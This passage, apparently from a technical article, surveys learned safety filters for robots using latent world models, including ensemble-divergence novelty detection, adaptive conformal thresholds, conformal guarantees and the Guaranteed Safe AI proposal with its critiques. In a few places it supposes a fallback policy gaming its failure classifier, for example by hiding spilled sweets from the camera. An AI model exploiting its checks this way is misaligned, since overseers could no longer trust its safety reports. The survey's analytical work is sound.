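H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes the randomness that every network predicts and leaves their disagreement. (The particular version is the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which has an exact formula for normal distributions.)

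Suppose one network predicts that a push will move a block 1 cm and another predicts 3 cm. J is 0.67 if both give a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, but only 0.03 if both give 4 cm, because the two distributions then nearly coincide. J is zero when the predicted distributions are identical, even if both are badly wrong.

UNISafe compares J with a threshold q and combines the result with the failure classifier's margin l(z):

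new margin = min{ l(z), c(q − J) }

where c is a positive constant and J is the divergence of the transition that led to z. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if J exceeds q, so the new failure set is the union of known failures and unfamiliar transitions. The software then computes V from this margin by reinforcement learning in the world model. An ordinary novelty alarm sounds only when the robot is already in an unfamiliar situation, whereas UNISafe's fallback policy learns to steer away beforehand.

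The threshold comes from split conformal prediction applied to whole trajectories. In one task, Seo and colleagues found, for each of 100 held-out trajectories, the value of J that 95% of its steps stayed below. They set q to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of its steps exceed q.

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how often UNISafe misses an unfamiliar transition, because there were no examples of those to calibrate on. A signal of random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee. Only experiments can show whether J rises in dangerous situations.

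### Which signal detects an unseen failure?

In the first experiment, a simulated car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line. The world model learned from 1,000 drives that never crossed this limit, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. Seo and colleagues compared several signals, each with a threshold calibrated on the same held-out data. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states.

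| Signal | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states rejected | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble divergence J | 5% | 7% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Plain spread of the ensemble's predictions | 3% | 12% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Density of latent state and action | 13% | 2% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Density of latent state alone | 44% | 1% | 0.77 | 64% |

The density signals come from a network that estimates how common a latent state, or a latent state paired with an action, is in the training data. The density of the state alone works badly because when the world model can't predict the result of an action, it often outputs a familiar state, which has a high density. A signal therefore has to depend on the action as well as the predicted state.

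J and the density of state and action differ by only 0.02 in balanced accuracy, but much more in the second and third columns. The density signal passes more than twice as many unsafe states as J, and the car then leaves the safe region in 23% of drives instead of 3%. J is better than the plain spread, which Seo and colleagues call total uncertainty, mainly because it rejects fewer safe states, but the plain spread passes fewer unsafe ones.

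This experiment suits novelty avoidance because everything unfamiliar was also a failure. In a second experiment, a car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data consisted of 1,000 expert drives that kept clear of danger and 50 random ones. A filter that used only known failures misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of drives from 181 difficult starting states in which it faced the obstacle, compared with 63% for the other filter. Over all starting states, the two filters were about equal, at 97% and 98%.

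UNISafe's advantage over the other filter disappeared with more failure data. With no random drives, balanced accuracy was 0.84 for UNISafe and 0.50 for the other filter, which is no better than guessing. With 500 or 1,000 random drives, it was 0.97 for both. Novelty avoidance is therefore most useful when examples of failure are missing.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

In the next, more realistic task, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

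| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Trained on successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| UNISafe: known and unfamiliar failures | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty instead of J | 18% | 28% | 54% |

The filter trained on successes had no failure classifier, so it could detect a failure only as something unfamiliar. It did about as well as the filter that used only known failures, and combining the two sources of information worked better than either alone.

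The version with total uncertainty failed two percentage points less often than UNISafe, a difference small enough to be chance, although Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe achieves the lowest failure rate. J clearly improved completion, reducing unfinished runs from 28% to 8%, but UNISafe still failed in one run out of five. With a different task policy, trained to imitate safe demonstrations, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15% but raised unfinished runs from 4% to 28%.

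In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The world model learned from 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures. The researchers replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with a filter for known failures only, and in 8% with UNISafe. However, replayed commands don't respond to the filter's corrections, so the replays can't show whether the robot would have finished the game.

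### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong, as in the earlier example of five networks that predicted dry-road braking on a wet road. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests UNISafe for this kind of failure. A simulated car steers around obstacles and enters a slippery zone that multiplies its speed by 1.5. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without the zone.

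J hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of J over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The ensemble had learned to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. If neither looks unusual, the networks give their usual predictions, even though the physics has changed. J would rise only if the road looked different or the car did something unusual.

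*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* offers a general explanation. It argues that when a model has a bias that the estimation method ignores, the estimate attributes too much uncertainty to randomness and too little to lack of knowledge. Larger models may not help. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* describes an "epistemic uncertainty collapse" as networks become more complex, in experiments ranging from simple networks to large vision models.

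Predicting many steps ahead creates a further problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied recurrent state-space models, the type of world model that UNISafe uses. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks and predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They also ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

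The ensemble's disagreement started high when predictions began from unfamiliar states, but quickly fell to the level for familiar states. It stayed low throughout when they began from familiar states. The error in the predicted body positions kept growing in both cases. Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictions drift towards regions of latent space with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. They present their plots of this drift as observations rather than a definitive finding, but their measurements clearly show that disagreement did not track the real error.

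An ensemble trained directly on body positions made unstable predictions from unfamiliar states, but its uncertainty also rose, so the error was at least visible. The recurrent models instead made plausible predictions that were too favourable, and they systematically overestimated the rewards the robot would earn.

UNISafe partly avoids this problem because V records the lowest margin along the whole path. If the first unfamiliar step pushes J above the threshold, the later fall in J can't cancel it. But this doesn't help when each step looks familiar and small errors accumulate. That could happen in the block task, where the fallback policy learned from predictions up to 30 steps long.

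### Adjusting to errors as they appear

A robot can also compare its predictions with what actually happens. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, uses each new error to adjust an error bound while the system runs. It keeps a list of past errors and sets the bound at the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the list. After each step, it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where α is the target rate of misses, λ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the bound, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take αₜ from 0.2 to zero, and the bound then becomes infinite, so the next step has to be a hit.

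Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

whatever process produced the errors. The result therefore doesn't need exchangeability. But it limits only the number of misses, not when they occur, and they could all occur just before a crash.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that applies this rule to the filter's threshold. When the filter approves an action, the critic has predicted its safety value, Q. After the next observation, the software recalculates that value from the discounted safety equation. If the new value is lower, the difference counts as an error, so a drop from 2.0 to 1.4 is an error of 0.6. Large errors raise the threshold, and the filter then overrides the task policy sooner. Huriot and colleagues object that UNISafe can keep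 a robot out of unseen regions that are safe, whereas ACoFi doesn't penalise novelty.

In a simulated driving task with random changes to speed and steering, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, from 3.4 with the same filter and a fixed threshold. In a harder navigation task, ACoFi with α = 0.1 reduced them from 140 to 20 per 1,000 steps. The robot reached only 0.8 goals per run in that task, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter.

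An "unsafe step" here is one where the learned V is too low, not necessarily a collision. The guarantee limits how often V turns out lower than ACoFi predicted, but V itself may be wrong, so Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the car crashed. The critic had learned from the wrong world model, so its old and new estimates matched even though both were wrong for the actual road.

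### Measuring the prediction error directly

At each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's prediction error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds.

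This is worst-case analysis with a radius that grows when predictions go wrong. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, the lowest V among latent states within that radius fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time. A large error far from any obstacle has less effect, because all the latent states within the radius may still have a high V.

To keep the search among realistic latent states, Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calibrated on earlier trajectories. Their theorem covers the capped radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps whose error exceeds it is at most

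α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_cal and α_traj are the tolerances used to calibrate the cap. With the settings from their robot simulation, a run of 100 steps gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. The theorem therefore permits the error to exceed the radius on 47% of steps, and says nothing about how many of them end in failure.

The theorem also assumes that the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Cao and Bansal note that this assumption can fail when the filter takes recovery actions that are missing from the calibration data. A slippery zone that was absent from those data also breaks it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the situation the method is meant for. Without the cap, the bound from adaptive conformal inference would still hold there.

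The search is also limited to the next latent state. V is still computed as if the world model's predictions after that were correct, whereas the Isaacs equation allows for the worst error at every later step.

Like the quadrotors' online check, the filter detects an error only after it has occurred. The car with exact brakes needs 8 m to stop from 8 m/s. If it reaches a slippery patch 12 m from the wall and its speed jumps to 12 m/s, it needs 18 m and will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. A filter that had allowed for such a jump in advance would have kept the car further from the wall. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

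The measured error also depends on the encoder. Hansen and Wang (2026) point out in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that a world model's encoder, dynamics and image decoder can each fail independently. If the encoder gives almost the same latent state to an upright vase and a tilting one, the measured error can stay small while the vase falls.

### Tests with a vase and a tomato

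Cao and Bansal compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods. They then disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time step or by giving it old camera images. Their filter had the highest success rate under these disturbances, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

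UNISafe achieved this partly by stalling. J repeatedly rose above the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm often stopped making progress. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks often disagree because manipulation involves so many different images, actions and contacts. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under the disturbances. They defend this by arguing that a failure is irreversible while an unfinished run does no damage, but the same argument favours UNISafe.

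The hardware test used a robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers recorded 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- In normal conditions, all four filters rescued a significant number of the runs that had failed.
- When the arm jerked the dustpan suddenly, UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued many runs. ACoFi and the basic latent filter rescued few.
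- When the camera images were ten steps old, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued the most runs, and the best of the others rescued 50% fewer.

An ensemble can detect the sudden jerk because it is an unfamiliar action. Old images each look normal on their own, and in the run that Cao and Bansal plot, J stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong. The two signals therefore detect different problems. Searching for the lowest V raised the filter's time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

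### Dangers missed and harmless actions blocked

The experiments suggest the following weaknesses.

| Signal | Dangers it can miss | Harmless behaviour it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible prediction (LUCID) | Effects absent from the data behind the plausible set | Actions whose only bad outcomes are impossible ones left in the set |
| Density of latent states | Unfamiliar actions that the world model predicts will lead to familiar states | Rare but safe states |
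| Ensemble divergence (UNISafe) | Errors that all the networks share, and small errors that accumulate | Unfamiliar but safe places and movements |
| Change in the safety value (ACoFi) | Errors that the critic shares with the world model | Safe actions after the critic has been too optimistic |
| Measured prediction error (Cao and Bansal) | Sudden changes close to failure, and errors in the encoder | Safe actions near a hazard after a harmless prediction error |

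None of these signals measures danger itself. In Seo and colleagues' obstacle test, the car could safely avoid the obstacle by driving into an area that the data didn't cover. To stop UNISafe from penalising this, they tracked the car's true position during training and switched off the novelty penalty there. This required knowing that the unfamiliar area was harmless and having position data that a robot working only from images wouldn't have.

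The Jenga experiments also included unfamiliar scenes. When the target block's colour was changed, J stayed low and the robot continued. When the scene looked very different from the training data, J exceeded the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot halted to wait for a person. Halting is reasonable for a robot arm on a table, but a drone or a car on a motorway may have no safe way to halt.

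Better uncertainty estimates can't prevent every unnecessary refusal, because the latent state may lack the information that separates safe from unsafe. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar recorded cases, each a latent state and an action, into cells and count the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 safe cases do, the overlap is 30%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 30 to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe case.

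Their filter also differs from UNISafe's by calibrating its threshold on held-out unsafe actions, so the conformal guarantee limits the probability of accepting a dangerous action rather than the rate of false alarms. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded unsafe cases. But the guarantee covers only new dangers that are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so it can't replace novelty avoidance for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

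In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared using the safety labels in three places: a classifier on top of a finished world model, the training of the world model, and a separate encoder. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same conformal level, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model discards, but only if the robot's sensors recorded them. If a dry road and an icy one produce the same sensor readings, a filter that uses only those readings cannot tell the roads apart.

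## Who decides what counts as failure, and what happens to the rest?

A filter may not prevent a harm that nobody included in the failure set, even if its sensors are perfect and its model is exact. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee. Its engineers have defined failure as a collision and proved that the filter prevents collisions with probability at least 99.9%. The margin is the distance to the nearest object. If the arm tips the cup while it is 40 cm from everything else, the margin is still 40 cm and V is still positive, so the filter allows the action and the coffee spills. The spill doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only collisions.

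The filter can even cause a spill when its fallback policy avoids a collision as intended. When a cup slows down, the surface of the coffee tilts, with a slope equal to the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. If the fallback policy brakes the arm at 5 m/s² and gravity is 10 m/s², the slope is 0.5. In a cup 8 cm wide, the coffee then rises 2 cm at the front, so it spills if it was within 1 cm of the rim.

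To add spills to the failure set, the engineers need extra state variables for the coffee, a model of how it moves and a second margin function. The combined margin is the smaller of the two. They also have to recompute V using the combined margin, because a state can be safe in separate calculations for collisions and spills even when one or the other is unavoidable. Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s, 15 cm from a cupboard. This state is safe in the collision calculation because the arm can stop within 10 cm by braking at 5 m/s². It is also safe in the spill calculation, which doesn't include the cupboard, because the arm can brake at up to 2.5 m/s² without spilling the coffee. But stopping that gently takes 20 cm, so the arm must either hit the cupboard or spill the coffee.

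Nakamura and colleagues list having to recompute V for every new constraint as a limitation of their latent filter. They also mention other household failures, such as pulling a mug from a cupboard so quickly that other dishes fall. A home contains far more of these than an engineer is likely to list. Treating unfamiliar states as failures catches some of the unlisted ones, but it doesn't help with harms that are common in the training data. If the data includes many spills, the world model's networks can all make accurate, similar predictions of the next one, so a check for disagreement between them won't flag it.

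### Labels in place of formulas

With a failure classifier, like the one in the Skittles experiment, engineers don't have to write an equation for a spill, but someone still has to decide which images show one. Nakamura and colleagues counted a single Skittle outside the bag as a failure. In their block-lifting task, they counted a red block as fallen once it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of lying flat. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot that pours rice and counted a spill only when more than five grains were visible, so a robot that dropped four grains every time would never be counted as failing.

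Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could label the images in future. The definition of failure would then depend on the instructions engineers give the model and on the model's mistakes.

The guarantee also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The software computes V from the learned margin, so any theorem about V applies to the states the classifier marks as failures, which may differ from those people would call failures. The safe set shrinks if the classifier marks harmless states as failures, and the filter may lead the robot into real failures that the classifier misses. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution for V would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

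A low miss rate on labelled images can be misleading. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the spills in held-out images. If the filter prevents every spill the classifier would recognise, the classifier misses 100% of the spills that still happen. Training the fallback policy can make this worse, because the policy learns to reach states with a high margin, including states where the margin is wrongly high. For instance, a policy might learn to hold the bag between the camera and the spilled sweets.

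### Choosing the failure at run time

With a fixed classifier, the people who label the images decide what counts as failure before anyone uses the robot. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2026) leaves part of that decision to the user, who gives the robot a picture of an outcome to avoid. In its hardware test, a robot arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, and the picture shows chocolates in the area that must stay clear.

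The encoder turns this picture into a latent state c, and the filter compares the current latent state z with it. With the sign convention used here, the margin is

l(z; c) = s − sim(P(z), P(c))

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The state is a failure when its similarity to the picture exceeds the threshold s. P is a small network, called a projector, that keeps the features on which similarity should depend. In the sweeping task, the researchers trained it on 300 labelled trajectories so that similarity reflected how close together the chocolates were in two images.

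The software learns V and the fallback policy inside the world model, with c as an extra input. During training, it treats random images from the world model's dataset as outcomes to avoid. The same two networks therefore cover many failure sets, and a new image requires no retraining.

The engineers set the threshold s using split conformal prediction. They collect pairs of images that the user would regard as the same failure, then choose s so that a new such pair is similar enough to count with at least a chosen probability, which was 90% in the sweeping task. In a simulated driving task, the researchers calibrated s for failure regions with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, distances that include a small extra margin in the filter.

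The flexible filter was slightly less accurate than a fixed one. Across 50 constraint images in the driving task, it classified 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a fixed latent filter trained on a single failure region. Its fallback policy avoided failure from 92% of the starting states where this was possible, compared with 91% for the fixed filter's policy. Without the projector, the flexible filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe, because similarity between raw latent states doesn't match what people mean by a similar failure.

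On the real robot, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas and replayed the commands through AnySafe. The chocolates came closer to the forbidden area than the threshold allowed less than 2% of the time. AnySafe had a higher success rate than three fixed filters, each trained for one area of the table. When the picture showed an area between two of those areas, only AnySafe detected the danger.

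Agrawal and colleagues note that their method assumes the picture resembles the world model's training images and that the projector needs many detailed labels. They also calibrate s on similarity but apply it to V, so the conformal guarantee doesn't cover errors in the learned V.

The projector also limits the user to choosing where a failure occurs, because the designer has already chosen what kind of failure it can be. The projector learned only about the chocolates' positions, so if the user supplied a picture of crushed chocolates, the filter would probably keep all chocolates out of that spot, crushed or whole.

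In one of their driving tests, when V received only the projector's outputs, the fallback policy succeeded from 50% of the starting states instead of 92%. The projector had discarded the car's heading, which doesn't affect whether the car is in the forbidden region now but largely determines whether it can stay out.

### When the latent state lacks the hazard

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when a world model's latent state omits something that safety depends on. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether the system is failing now, from a prediction gap, where a failure is obvious once it happens but the observations give too little warning.

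One experiment created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. Failure meant heating the wax above 72°C. One filter used colour images, and another also used an infrared camera. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17.

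A filter can detect danger and still respond with a useless action. The colour-only filter failed even though it intervened at a lower temperature, on average, than the other one, because its fallback policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded lift that the researchers examined, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that raising the pan would overheat the wax.

Ordinary accuracy can hide an estimation gap. A simple classifier could tell from the colour images whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases, which sounds adequate. But most of the cases were safe, and a classifier that always answers "safe" when 90% of cases are safe is 90% accurate while revealing nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the share of the uncertainty about safety that an observation removes:

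share = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Y is the safety label, X is the observation, and H(Y | X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. The share was 22% for colour images, 80% for infrared and 85% for both together. These are lower bounds because they come from a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output. A low figure can also mean that the information is present in a form the classifier can't use.

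The researchers then trained a third world model, which received only colour images but had to predict infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. But the estimated share was still only 15%, and the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often earlier than necessary. Predicting infrared images probably taught the model that lifting the pan reduces the risk, but this training couldn't reveal how hot the wax was.

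In the experiment on the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill clearly once it has started, but not whether the bottle contains anything. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for over half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

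Kim and colleagues corrected the optimism by calibrating each filter's threshold on these 50 spills, with a target miss rate of 12%. After calibration, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. To be about as safe as the other filter, the one with less information had to block far more harmless actions.

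### What a poor latent state costs

Mootz and colleagues measure overlap as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe case. This share sets a lower limit on that downside.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe cases and bⱼ unsafe ones. To accept no recorded unsafe case, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1. The share of safe cases it refuses is therefore at least

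(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells refuses exactly this share, so the limit can't be any higher.

A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and so refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. But if two situations have the same latent state, no filter that relies on that state can distinguish them. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For the planner's latent state described below, the overlap was at least 97% with 50 cells and about 85% with 200, so it is useful only for comparing latent states at the same resolution.

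Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, the software placed a block at a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but didn't affect the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counted as a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the push or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

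One filter used the planner's own latent state, one used a latent state trained jointly for planning and safety, and one used a separate latent state trained only on safety labels. All three were calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained jointly | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
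| Separate, safety only | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's encoder did not retain the block, although the block was visible in its input images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter on the separate latent state was correct for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

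Yet the filter on the planner's latent state met its 2% limit. It accepted 1.8% of hazards overall because it detected walls well, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. A conformal guarantee on the miss rate across all failures can therefore hide a much higher miss rate for one kind of failure.

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The filter using the separate latent state cut these figures to 6% and 1%. The filter using the planner's latent state cut them to 1% and 3%, a lower total, largely because it so often stopped the ball from getting anywhere. The separate latent state made the filter much less restrictive, but this test doesn't show that it made the ball safer overall.

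These results come from one environment and one world model, and the goal percentages cover 109 episodes. The filter on the separate latent state used a different classifier in the planner test than when its 16% refusal rate was measured. The 2% limit applies to hazards like those in the random data, and a planner may produce a different mix of hazards.

A new encoder could recover the block in the maze because the camera had recorded it, but measuring the temperature of the wax required another sensor. A separate safety encoder also makes the choice of labels more important. The encoder learned to represent the block because contact with it was labelled a hazard. If the maze had also contained an unlabelled puddle, nothing in the encoder's training would have encouraged it to represent the puddle.

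### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of guarantee from individual machines to AI systems in general. They argue that testing alone can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden failures. Their approach requires a world model that predicts an AI system's effects, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may instead prove a limit on the probability of a violation.

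A safety filter with a proof has the same structure as the framework Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The learned dynamics and their error bound are the world model, the failure set is the specification, and computing V is the verification step. But Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that people can inspect, and they rank a trained black-box simulator only one level above having no world model. The latent world models in these filters can fairly be described as trained black-box simulators.

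A simple formula bounds how much model error weakens a safety proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. There is no comparable formula for an incomplete specification, because nobody can put a number on the harms it leaves out.

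Their definition calls for a specification that expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They rank possible specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a specification that would encode everything people might want in every context. The coffee arm's collision rule would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. A rule that a spill classifier must never report a failure would be close to level 4, where a logical formula relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts.

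Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is a vague term with disputed cases. They also warn about proxies, which are easily measured substitutes for harm. A proxy may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A fallback policy that exploits errors in a spill classifier would be a small example.

They suggest several ways to specify broad harms anyway:

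- Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, which engineers could build on.
- Software could learn a specification from human judgements, although even unlimited data often fit several incompatible specifications.
- A deliberately strict rule could guarantee safety by ruling out many harmless actions too, for example by requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world.
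- AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates disagree.

The last suggestion seems the most practical for safety filters. A program could search for an action that a collision rule permits but a broader rule forbids, such as tipping the cup, and ask a person whether it should be allowed. This would help engineers find omissions, but it couldn't show that they had found them all.

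Dalrymple and colleagues add that some valuable specifications are narrow enough to write now, such as one for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because they too need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to advocates of those approaches, but broad specifications are still hard to write. Their example of a household robot requires that no harm comes to humans, but gives no formula for harm.

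*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, singles out two critiques as the most substantive. One is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, by Andrew Dickson, and the other is a talk that Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave under the title *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One critic who commented on the defence called it "risible" to claim that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A partly sympathetic reply agreed that most of the proposed methods are undeveloped, but argued that AI could still help make software more secure.

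In another comment on the defence, a critic asks how anyone could write a specification to stop AI systems from exploiting human psychology, or a model that covers all the ways people might react. The critic also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with a provably correct result.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. This treats human behaviour like the error set D in a safety filter, and it has the same weakness. If the set contains everything a person might do, the system may have no provably safe action, but a narrower set might omit the reaction that matters. The method therefore looks more promising for a pedestrian's possible movements than for a person's possible beliefs.

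A guarantee depends on assumptions that can stop being true, so monitoring a system while it runs is still useful. The quadrotors' in-flight check, for example, was useful when a fan made their error bound wrong. The critic who called the claim risible thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but goes too far in saying it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues' own example of a self-driving car includes monitors that check the world model's assumptions on the road, and a smaller set of core safety rules for when those assumptions fail. However, a monitor that checks for prediction errors would not react to the coffee on the kitchen floor if the world model had correctly predicted the spill.
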